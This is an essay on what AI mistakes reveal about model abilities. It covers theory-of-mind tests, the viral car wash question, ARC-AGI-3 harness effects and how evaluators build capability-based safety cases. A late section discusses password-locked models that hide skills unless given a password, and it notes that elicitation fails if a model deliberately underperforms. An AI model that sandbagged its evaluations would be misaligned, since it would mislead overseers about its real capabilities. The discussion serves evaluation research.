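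The DMV's order avoided most of that downside by covering only freeways, and it lasts only until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The DMV could limit the order this way because the failures were predictable, happening on one kind of road and mostly in one kind of situation. If the cars had made equally dangerous mistakes at random across the city, the DMV would have had no safe part of the service to leave running.

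## Does an absurd mistake show that the ability is missing?

California's regulator treated Waymo's mistakes as a danger to road workers. People also use an AI system's mistakes as evidence that it never had an ability it seemed to have. When a chatbot explains a rule correctly and then breaks it in a way no competent person would, critics conclude that its earlier successes came from memorised text or some other shortcut.

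Ullman (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates", which is the strongest form of the claim. Suppose a machine gets 100 small products such as 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but a machine that had only memorised a times table would also get the small products right, so only the large product can show whether this one can multiply.

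Ullman was writing about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Another researcher, Kosinski, had concluded that language models passed standard tests of it about as well as nine-year-olds. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted, with 99% probability, that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that Sam would have no reason to believe the label. The model still gave chocolate a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

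*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument a formal basis. It starts with why short exams work for people. People could misunderstand what a haiku is in countless ways, but they do so in only a few. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

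In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model that answers them correctly but misapplies the concept must have an interpretation outside F_h, so the exam isn't a valid test of that model.

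The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as apparent evidence of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then acknowledged that they didn't rhyme.

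These models are old now, but the argument doesn't depend on the percentages. It is a good reason to distrust exams designed for people, but weaker evidence of what a model lacks. If a definition is poor evidence of understanding, a tester has to look at how the model uses the concept, and these models used it correctly more often than not. The framework also assumes that a model always judges a given example the same way. A model that gets the same example right nine times in ten has no single interpretation f, and neither its one error nor its nine successes prove whether it understands the concept.

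### Competence and performance

Ullman's multiplication example leaves out the conditions of the test. Most people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads but right with pen and paper. The mistake comes from the limits of their memory, and nobody would conclude from it that they had never learned to multiply.

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance, which allows for an absurd mistake even when the ability is present. Millière and Rathkopf adapt the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well on an exam by cheating or a competent student panics and does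 badly.

Psychologists who study people guard against both mistaking a success for ability and mistaking a failure for a lack of it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against the first error, so they suspect a trick behind every success but take failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf think this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as human. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière writes that linguists have gone further and used the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models as irrelevant to their theories, which he thinks may be premature.

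Nanda and colleagues observed competence without performance in a small neural network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network had formed a general method for these sums while it still scored poorly on new ones. Memorised answers were interfering, and the scores improved once further training had removed them. A tester who saw only the wrong answers would have concluded that the network had no general method.

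### What else a test demands

Tests often require skills besides the one they are meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra requirements auxiliary task demands. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) measured the effect of one such demand on tests of whether models can tell grammatical sentences, such as "Every child has studied", from ungrammatical ones, such as "Every child have studied".

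In one method, the researchers showed the model both sentences and asked for the number of the better one. In the other, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each sentence, without asking it a question, and counted a success if the grammatical one was more probable. They used 735 pairs of sentences and six models, the strongest of which were versions of GPT-3.5.

The models generally did better when the researchers read off the probabilities than when they asked the models a question. To answer the question, a model had to know the grammar and also judge a sentence, and sometimes it failed only at the judging. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

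They also quote an opponent of this defence. Roni Katzir wrote in 2023 that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". A person who misreads a difficult sentence can go back and work it out, but Katzir thought more time wouldn't help a language model. That hasn't held up, since a larger reasoning budget now often turns a wrong answer into a right one. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the *blank* were too big. With nothing else changed, the model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more.

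Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

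*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Chaz Firestone with the point, made in 2020, that the way testers give a task to people and to machines can hide what either can do. It also cites later work showing that auxiliary demands can mask what models can do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dispute over the remedy between researchers who want identical tests for people and models and others who want tests suited to each. Identical tests are reasonable for comparing how well people and models handle a bare question, but they are a poor way to find out whether an ability exists, because the same question can be clear to a person and unclear to a model.

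Defenders of AI could excuse any failure by blaming auxiliary demands. Millière and Rathkopf effectively require that the demand actually lower the score and that it be separate from the ability being tested. Having to judge sentences on request meets both conditions when that ability is grammar.

Ullman's stories are harder to classify. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) reports that models did significantly better when the researchers spelled out inferences that people make without being told. For instance, a person reading about a transparent bag assumes that Sam looks at it and recognises popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that traced many errors on such tests to models' limited knowledge of how the world works rather than a failure to represent beliefs. If so, the mistakes would show that models lack an ability, but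 not the one the test was meant to measure.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots about a car that needed washing and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two camps on social media. One user wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test", while another called it a "stupid and unclear example".

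The second complaint is weak. The question tests whether the model notices that the car has to be at the car wash, so leaving this unstated doesn't add an auxiliary demand.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran each model ten more times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

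Some of the right answers were odd too. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar gave the correct answer, to drive, but its reasoning was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Its answers in the next ten runs used much the same reasoning but concluded each time that the user should walk, so the one right answer was performance without competence.

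Wunderlich also had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". This is evidence against the view that nobody who understood the matter would make such a mistake. About 2,850 people made it, and almost all of them must have known that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Some may have clicked without reading, but half of the random clickers would have been right by luck, so random clicking would explain all the errors only if 57% of the participants did it. More likely, many people saw "50 meters" and answered too quickly.

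The comparison is rough because the people had two buttons and no space for reasoning, while the models had to write some reasoning. Also, the 71.5% is the share of people who answered correctly when each was asked once, so it doesn't mean a typical person would get the question right seven times in ten.

### One model with six prompts

Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. One of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an experiment on that model shows the conclusion was too strong. For *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked the model a 100-metre version of the question 20 times with each of six prompts.

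| What the prompt contained | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user's car | 6 |
| The role and an instruction to state the goal first | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the goal-first instruction | 19 |
| All of these and some further background | 20 |

One of the facts provided was that the car was parked in the user's driveway. If Sonnet 4.5 had failed only because it lacked this information, it should have done well once it had it, but it still got 14 of 20 wrong. The goal-first instruction contained nothing about cars. It came from STAR, a format for answering interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result in that order.

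Jo read what the model wrote under "task" and found that it was mainly about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. So the model could supply the missing premise and act on it, but it never did so in 20 attempts when given only the question. These results don't settle whether the instruction brought out an ability or supplied part of the reasoning.

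A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the same goal-first prompt. Jo then added the STAR instruction to the prompt of a working product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions. The same model got 0 out of 20 right with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it has reasoned. One response began with "Short answer: Walk", then correctly explained that the car had to be there.

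### Recurrence across variants

A wrong answer may show that a system lacks an ability, or it may be a lapse, where the system has the ability but fails to use it. Rewording the question helps to tell these apart, because a lapse caused by odd wording should disappear when the wording changes. Ullman reported that GPT-3.5 answered a question wrongly when it contained an accidental double space, but correctly when it had a single space.

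The car wash mistake is much more robust. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 pairs of everyday questions. One question in each pair has an unstated obstacle, which a small edit removes in the other. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

Among the questions with an obstacle, the models did worst on those like the car wash question, where something has to be at the destination. They got 73% of these right, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of obstacle. One question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models chose driving only 46% of the time.

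The pairs also catch models that are right for the wrong reason. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. A model that always recommends driving would pass the original question and fail this one. Li and colleagues therefore score what they call selectivity,

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model chooses the more demanding action (such as driving) when there is an obstacle, and p_R is how often it does so when there isn't. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1, or 0.

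Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time there was an obstacle, but it also chose the demanding action 18% of the time when there was none, which gave it a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.61. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, though this is inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most of the checkers agreed. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored slightly higher than the checkers.

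*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether the mistake extends beyond choices like walking or driving. It gave 12 models 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out but included plenty of numbers to calculate with. The requests involved, for example, carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres underwater or paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and declined to produce a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 54.8% of the requests, and eight models passed on fewer than 30%. Models did worse as the number of distracting figures rose.

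Models also make this mistake on questions that aren't about car washes. But the researchers rewrote their requests until a strong model failed on them, so the scores don't show how often models miss such problems in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an obstacle in Li and colleagues' short questions, yet it passed only 44.5% of Wu and colleagues' requests. Its ability to notice an unstated problem seems real but easy to overwhelm.

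Companies have released stronger models since both studies. Asking them the original question would reveal little because it is now famous and, as IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky put it, "it's been learned". New questions are more useful. On the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, the five best models were nearly always right on a single attempt. Absurd mistakes have become uncommon in the best models, which makes it more important to know what the remaining ones mean.

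### Recovery after a neutral hint

If a system has an ability but failed to use it, a nudge that doesn't contain the answer should often be enough to get the system to use it. After Sonnet 4.5 answered wrongly, Jo asked it how the car would get washed if the user was walking. With the question-only prompt, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. Jo admits that this follow-up was leading and suggests that "Are you sure?" would have been a better test.

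Wu and colleagues retested four models, using hints of different strengths, on requests the models had gone along with despite noticing a problem. When the researchers revealed the problem, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, every model passed more than 90% of the cases it had failed before. A mild hint to check whether the task was feasible worked as well for only two of the four models.

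The researchers conclude that the models' failure is one of "elicitation, not competence". This experiment alone doesn't support so general a claim, because it covered only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, those were 13% of all requests. On another 41%, it did the task without objecting. A second experiment gives broader support. The researchers put general instructions, such as checking first whether the task was feasible, before all 1,145 requests, and the two models they tried then passed substantially more of them.

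Knowing a fact is also different from using it at the right moment. A model may answer correctly that a slotted spoon can't hold water and still plan to carry water in one. It has the knowledge, but a user can't rely on it to spot such problems unprompted.

A hint can also seem to help by making a model more cautious about everything. Wu and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because all their requests were impossible. Li and colleagues tried three general hints, such as an instruction to list the conditions for reaching the goal, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by just 0.04. This doesn't contradict Jo's result, because some of these models had little room to improve at noticing obstacles. A fourth hint, which told the model to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's share of unnecessary demanding actions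 from 12% to about 43%. A test with only obstacle questions would have missed this harm, because the model's score on those questions barely changed.

A hint that corrects the mistake in one model can also fail in another. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gave the car wash question to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in 210 runs, and it recommended walking in 194 of them. The goal-first prompt that had worked well on Sonnet 4.5 failed in all 42 runs that used it, and letting the model reason at length barely helped. Although both models make the same absurd mistake, Sonnet 4.5 seems to have the ability and sometimes fail to use it, while Qwen3-8B seems much more likely to lack it.

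### A pattern that predicts new failures

Anyone who thinks a system relies on a shortcut should be able to name the shortcut and predict where it will fail next. Ullman did this with another theory-of-mind story. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John would look in the basket. Ullman reasoned that if the model had only learned that characters in such stories look in the wrong place, it would say the same about Mark, even though he had moved the cat himself. GPT-3.5 did, giving a 99% probability to Mark thinking that the cat was in the basket. A random error would have been no more likely on this question than on any other.

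For the car wash, the suspected shortcut is that short distances mean walking. Li and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. At each distance they calculated

s = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive"),

which is positive when the model favours walking. If a model understood that the car had to be there, s should be negative for the car wash at every distance, and the distance shouldn't matter.

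As distance increased, s fell in much the same way for both trips, but the car wash curve was lower by between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash throughout because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, not because it gave the car special weight. Even when the coffee was 10 metres away, s was only 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 for walking. The car wash lowered s by about 2.5, to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. In at least one of the models that got the question wrong, the car wash lowered s by four times as much, but the model preferred walking short distances so strongly that it still favoured walking.

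The failing models therefore do take the car into account, but they don't understand that it decides the answer on its own. A single question can easily fail to reveal this. If the car wash in the viral post had been 5 kilometres away, all seven models would have favoured driving, and nobody would have noticed anything wrong.

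## Does elicitation reveal an ability or supply it?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same in both tests. The model can learn these games perfectly if the adapted setup only let it use abilities it already had, but less of the score is due to the model if the setup supplied some of the ability. The car wash prompts raised the same problem on a smaller scale, but ARC-AGI-3 is a better case to study because ARC Prize and OpenAI have both explained what they changed.

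### What the adapter changed

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the rules of each game for itself. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people, so 70.3% isn't the share of games it solved.

A model usually produces private reasoning before it gives a visible answer. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the model's own notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves this reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read. When the record of a game gets too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

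OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the official test. The researchers found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

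When the researchers kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

Neither setting contains any information about the games. The human testers could remember their thinking from one move earlier, so the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its own products, so the adapter seems mainly to have removed a handicap.

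ARC Prize told OpenAI that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Writing good notes is a real skill, and the standard score measures it along with learning the game. The adapter score depends much less on the notes, so ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately.

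### The effect of reasoning depends on the harness

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

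Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard harness but less than one point with the adapter. The measured benefit of reasoning for this model on these games therefore depends heavily on the harness.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter with reasoning off beat the standard harness at maximum effort and cost slightly less, about $23,500 against $26,100. This complicates OpenAI's explanation, because with reasoning off there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the long history probably accounts for most of that gain.

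Oddly, the model also did worse with the standard harness at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning at all. This may be because the harness deletes private reasoning, along with any conclusions the model leaves there, whereas a model that can't reason privately has to put its conclusions in its notes. ARC Prize's table isn't enough to confirm this.

The choice of harness can also exaggerate progress between models. The Next Web criticises a widely shared comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison came from changing the setup.

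### Other measured gains

More computation has raised scores on earlier versions of the benchmark. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The extra computation roughly halved the errors. OpenAI had trained that model on the benchmark's public training set, so even the lower score reflected some preparation for the task.

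Tools can have a similar effect. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model scored 92.7% on that year's AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 99.5% when it could run Python code. The company warned against comparing the higher score with those of models without tools.

A scaffold can help by making a model criticise and revise its own answers. In 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% with a scaffold of this kind from the company Poetiq, according to ARC Prize. The cost rose from 81 cents to about $30 a task.

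The largest recent claim comes from *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* by Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents. Strands says its harness took Claude Opus 5 from a listed score of 30.16% to 99.95%, and presents this as evidence of how much intelligence goes to waste without a harness. But a harness can also add something the model lacked, and the two scores don't show whether this one did. The scores may also come from different sets of games.

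Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier gains like these in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To compare the techniques, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. If a search tool lets a model match another that has no such tool but was trained with five times as much computation, the tool's gain is 5.

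Most of the techniques the researchers reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The researchers ran no experiments of their own, and a technique with a gain of 20 on one benchmark may not help on another. Their measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of help, so a prompt that fixes the format of the answers and a search engine that finds them could both have a gain of 5.

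### From clearer instructions to further training

Clearer instructions are the easiest help to accept. If a marker rejects answers in feet, telling the model to use metres doesn't do any of the calculation for it. Instructions about method are harder to judge. The goal-first instruction from the car wash experiment told the model to take a step it might not have taken on its own. A user who has to add such an instruction only once, for all questions, has supplied a habit, but a user who has to work out which questions need it has done part of the thinking.

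Giving a model more attempts gives it no new information unless someone tells it whether each attempt was right. On a question with four options, a tester who says "wrong, try again" three times has revealed the answer. If the testers pick the right answer from a finished batch, they have supplied the judgement. When a proof checker picks it instead, the checker is part of the system, and the proof can fairly be credited to that system.

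A score achieved with tools is better evidence of a model's ability if the model built the tools itself. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to predict where the patrols would move, and a fourth to check those predictions against what happened. ARC Prize had provided the workspace, and Astra worked out what to put in it. If ARC Prize had also provided the maze solver, the same score would have been much weaker evidence of Astra's ability. ARC Prize still treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter.

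Tufa Labs, which won the competition's first milestone prize, relied on more human preparation. It used a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python, and its software converts the state of the game into Python variables, as ARC Prize describes. This spares the model some of the work of reading the screen. The team later won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. That is an impressive result for the system, but the language model deserves only part of the credit.

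Worked examples can draw out an ability a model already has or teach it a new one. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving 12 language models examples with randomly chosen labels, such as a glowing film review marked "negative". On many tasks, the models did almost as well as with correct labels. Random labels can't teach a model how to classify a review, so the examples seem to have helped by showing what kind of text and answer to expect.

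Other examples plainly do teach. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its prompt, could translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. The prompt supplied the language, but the experiment revealed an ability to learn a language from a book, which is arguably more impressive.

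Aristotle similarly distinguished a child who can know grammar only in the sense of being able to learn it from an adult who has learned it and can use it at any moment. A model that succeeds only after a long lesson is like the child, even if it processes the lesson in two seconds.

Expert hints come closer to giving the answer. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of hacking exercises, lets evaluators set each exercise whole or as a series of smaller questions that lead to the solution. An agent that succeeds only with the smaller questions may be able to carry out every step of an attack but not plan one. A novice attacker would also struggle to plan and could get little use from the agent, but an expert could supply the plan.

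Further training can reveal an ability that a model already has, even though it changes the model itself. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A little more training on a few good demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one hidden skill could also restore others that the demonstrations hadn't covered. A few demonstrations couldn't have taught those skills from nothing, so the models must already have had them.

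Elicitation can therefore reveal an ability even when it changes the model's weights, and it can supply one through a prompt alone. The amount of task information it gives the model is a better guide to which has happened than whether it comes as text, software or training.

### When the prompt contains the lesson

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar and colleagues (2024) worry that a carefully built prompt may teach the model the task or leak information about the answers. The score would then be weaker evidence of what the model could already do.

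This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Suppose an engineer reads a model's failures on a set of 50 accounting problems. The model failed to convert a currency, so she adds a reminder about currencies to the prompt. Then it counted a refund twice, so she adds a line about refunds. After 30 rounds, the prompt contains a good summary of what makes these 50 problems difficult. Each line looks like reasonable advice, but together they may supply most of the ability that the problems were supposed to test.

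One reply is that nobody uses a model on its own. A company deploys it with a prompt, tools and memory, and the customer doesn't care which part handles the currency. On this view, the system can do accounts if the engineer's prompt also works on next month's.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a similar argument about people. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, because he always has it with him and trusts what it contains. By that reasoning, a memory file that an AI agent always has available is plausibly part of the agent.

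The reply works only for help that is available wherever the system is used. An expert who spent a week writing the prompt for one demonstration won't be there for the next task. The reply also doesn't support a claim about the model alone. A developer who moves the model to a different scaffold needs to know which abilities will move with it, and so does a government worried about what thieves could do with stolen weights.

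### The lucky dart and the model that tries

In the 1970s, the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that doing something doesn't always prove an ability to do it. His example was a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. The player lacks the ability to hit it because they can't do it again when they want to.

This is compatible with the rule that one success refutes "AI can't do it", because "can" means something different in each. The lucky dart refutes the claim that this player will never hit the bull, but it doesn't show that the player can hit it on request, which is what a teammate needs to know.

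The number of throws also changes what counts as the task. A player who hits the bull with one dart in 1,000 can't hit it on request with a single dart. With 5,000 darts, the same player has a 99.3% chance of hitting it at least once, so they can reliably hit the bull within 5,000 darts.

Kenny's example is an objection to treating lucky successes as evidence of ability, but it doesn't rule out successes achieved with help. With the fullest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question correctly 20 times out of 20, which luck can't explain. The result doesn't settle whether Sonnet already had the ability or the prompt supplied it.

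Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin come closer to settling the question in *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?* (2024). They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes. The condition "if it tried" allows for an ability that a test misses because the model did something other than the task. For example, a model that continues a list of exam questions with more exam questions hasn't tried to answer them. Since models may not have intentions, Harding and Sharadin give "trying" a technical meaning that evaluators can apply.

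On this account, heavy prompting is fine as long as it only gets the model to attempt the task. The exam-question model may need a long prompt before it starts answering, but the prompt doesn't supply the answers. A model gets less credit when the prompt changes what an attempt would achieve, as the Kalamang grammar does. Without that prompt, Gemini would have lacked the vocabulary however much effort it made.

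Many prompts both reveal an ability and supply one. The goal-first instruction gets a model to attend to the real purpose of the trip, which sounds like getting it to try, but it also gives the model a procedure for doing so. Harding and Sharadin's account clarifies what the disagreement is about, but an evaluator still needs evidence about what a particular prompt did.

### What it takes to show that a model can't

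An evaluator who concludes from a failed test that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the test would have brought the ability out. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack. If the elicitation would bring out that ability 90% of the time, a failed test should lower the estimate to 9%, but if the elicitation would work only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

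An argument for safety therefore needs evidence about the elicitation as well as the result. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out one for a developer who wants to argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

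The developer first describes how the model could help an attacker. For each kind of help, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills, then decides how to test the model on them and reports the results. If the model fails, the developer argues that it lacks those skills and therefore couldn't help with the attacks that require them.

The argument fails if any step in it is wrong. If real attacks need less skill than the exercises, a model could fail every exercise and still be dangerous. If the test setup was poor, the model's failure doesn't show that it lacks the skills. The developer has to judge the setup against what an attacker might do, so matching the setup that ordinary customers use isn't enough.

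Evaluators can support the claim that they tried hard enough in several ways. METR reads through failures and asks whether a little more work would fix them. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic told its evaluators to assume that attackers might steal a model or get around its safety training, and so to test versions without that training.

OpenAI went further before it released the weights of gpt-oss, a model that anyone could then download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training gpt-oss to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats and at hacking exercises. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. For estimating the risk of release, it didn't matter whether the training revealed the skills or supplied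 them, because an attacker could have done the same training.

Their result is still limited by their training methods. A common way to check for this is to keep adding effort until the score stops rising, but a score can level off under one kind of help and still rise with another. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra gained only 3.4 points when going from extra-high to maximum reasoning effort. An evaluator who had varied nothing else could easily have put the model's ceiling somewhere in the mid-60s, but a different harness raised its score to 99.9%.

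Password-locked models offer a better check. An evaluator can lock a known skill in a model behind a password and ask a testing team that doesn't have the password to find the skill. If the team recovers it, their methods can bring out at least one ability that ordinary prompts miss. If they don't, their failure to find dangerous skills in other models shouldn't reassure anyone. All of these methods become less trustworthy if a model deliberately underperforms.

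### The same help on new tasks and for a weaker model

To find out what one kind of help contributes, an evaluator can hold it fixed and change everything else. The engineer with the accounting prompt should stop editing it and try it on 50 problems she has never seen. If the score drops back to where it started, her prompt contained the answers to the old problems, or something close to them. If the score stays high, the system has a more general ability, although the prompt may still have supplied part of it.

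A tourist can order coffee perfectly by reading Hungarian phrases aloud from a phrasebook, but anyone who asked an unexpected question would find that the tourist doesn't speak Hungarian.

In an example from the technical report on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few of the public games. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The model and harness together succeeded on only one of the two games, but someone who had seen only the 97.1% might have concluded that Opus 4.6 could learn unfamiliar games if it had the right software.

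The evaluator should also give the same help to a weaker model. Suppose a hint rules out two of the four options on every question in a test. A model that can only guess will go from 25% to 50%, so the hint by itself adds 25 points. If a strong model goes from 40% to 65% with the same hint, the improvement is no evidence of hidden knowledge.

ARC-AGI-3 nearly provides such a comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol got much the same help from OpenAI as GPT-6 Astra later got from the adapter, with its reasoning preserved and its history summarised. It scored 38.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. The two models played different sets of games, so the gap is only approximate, but it is still strong evidence that the adapter doesn't solve the games by itself and that most of GPT-6 Astra's success depends on something the older model lacked. The obvious next experiment for the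 Strands harness is to try it with a model far weaker than Opus 5. If that model also scores close to 100%, the harness accounts for most of the result.

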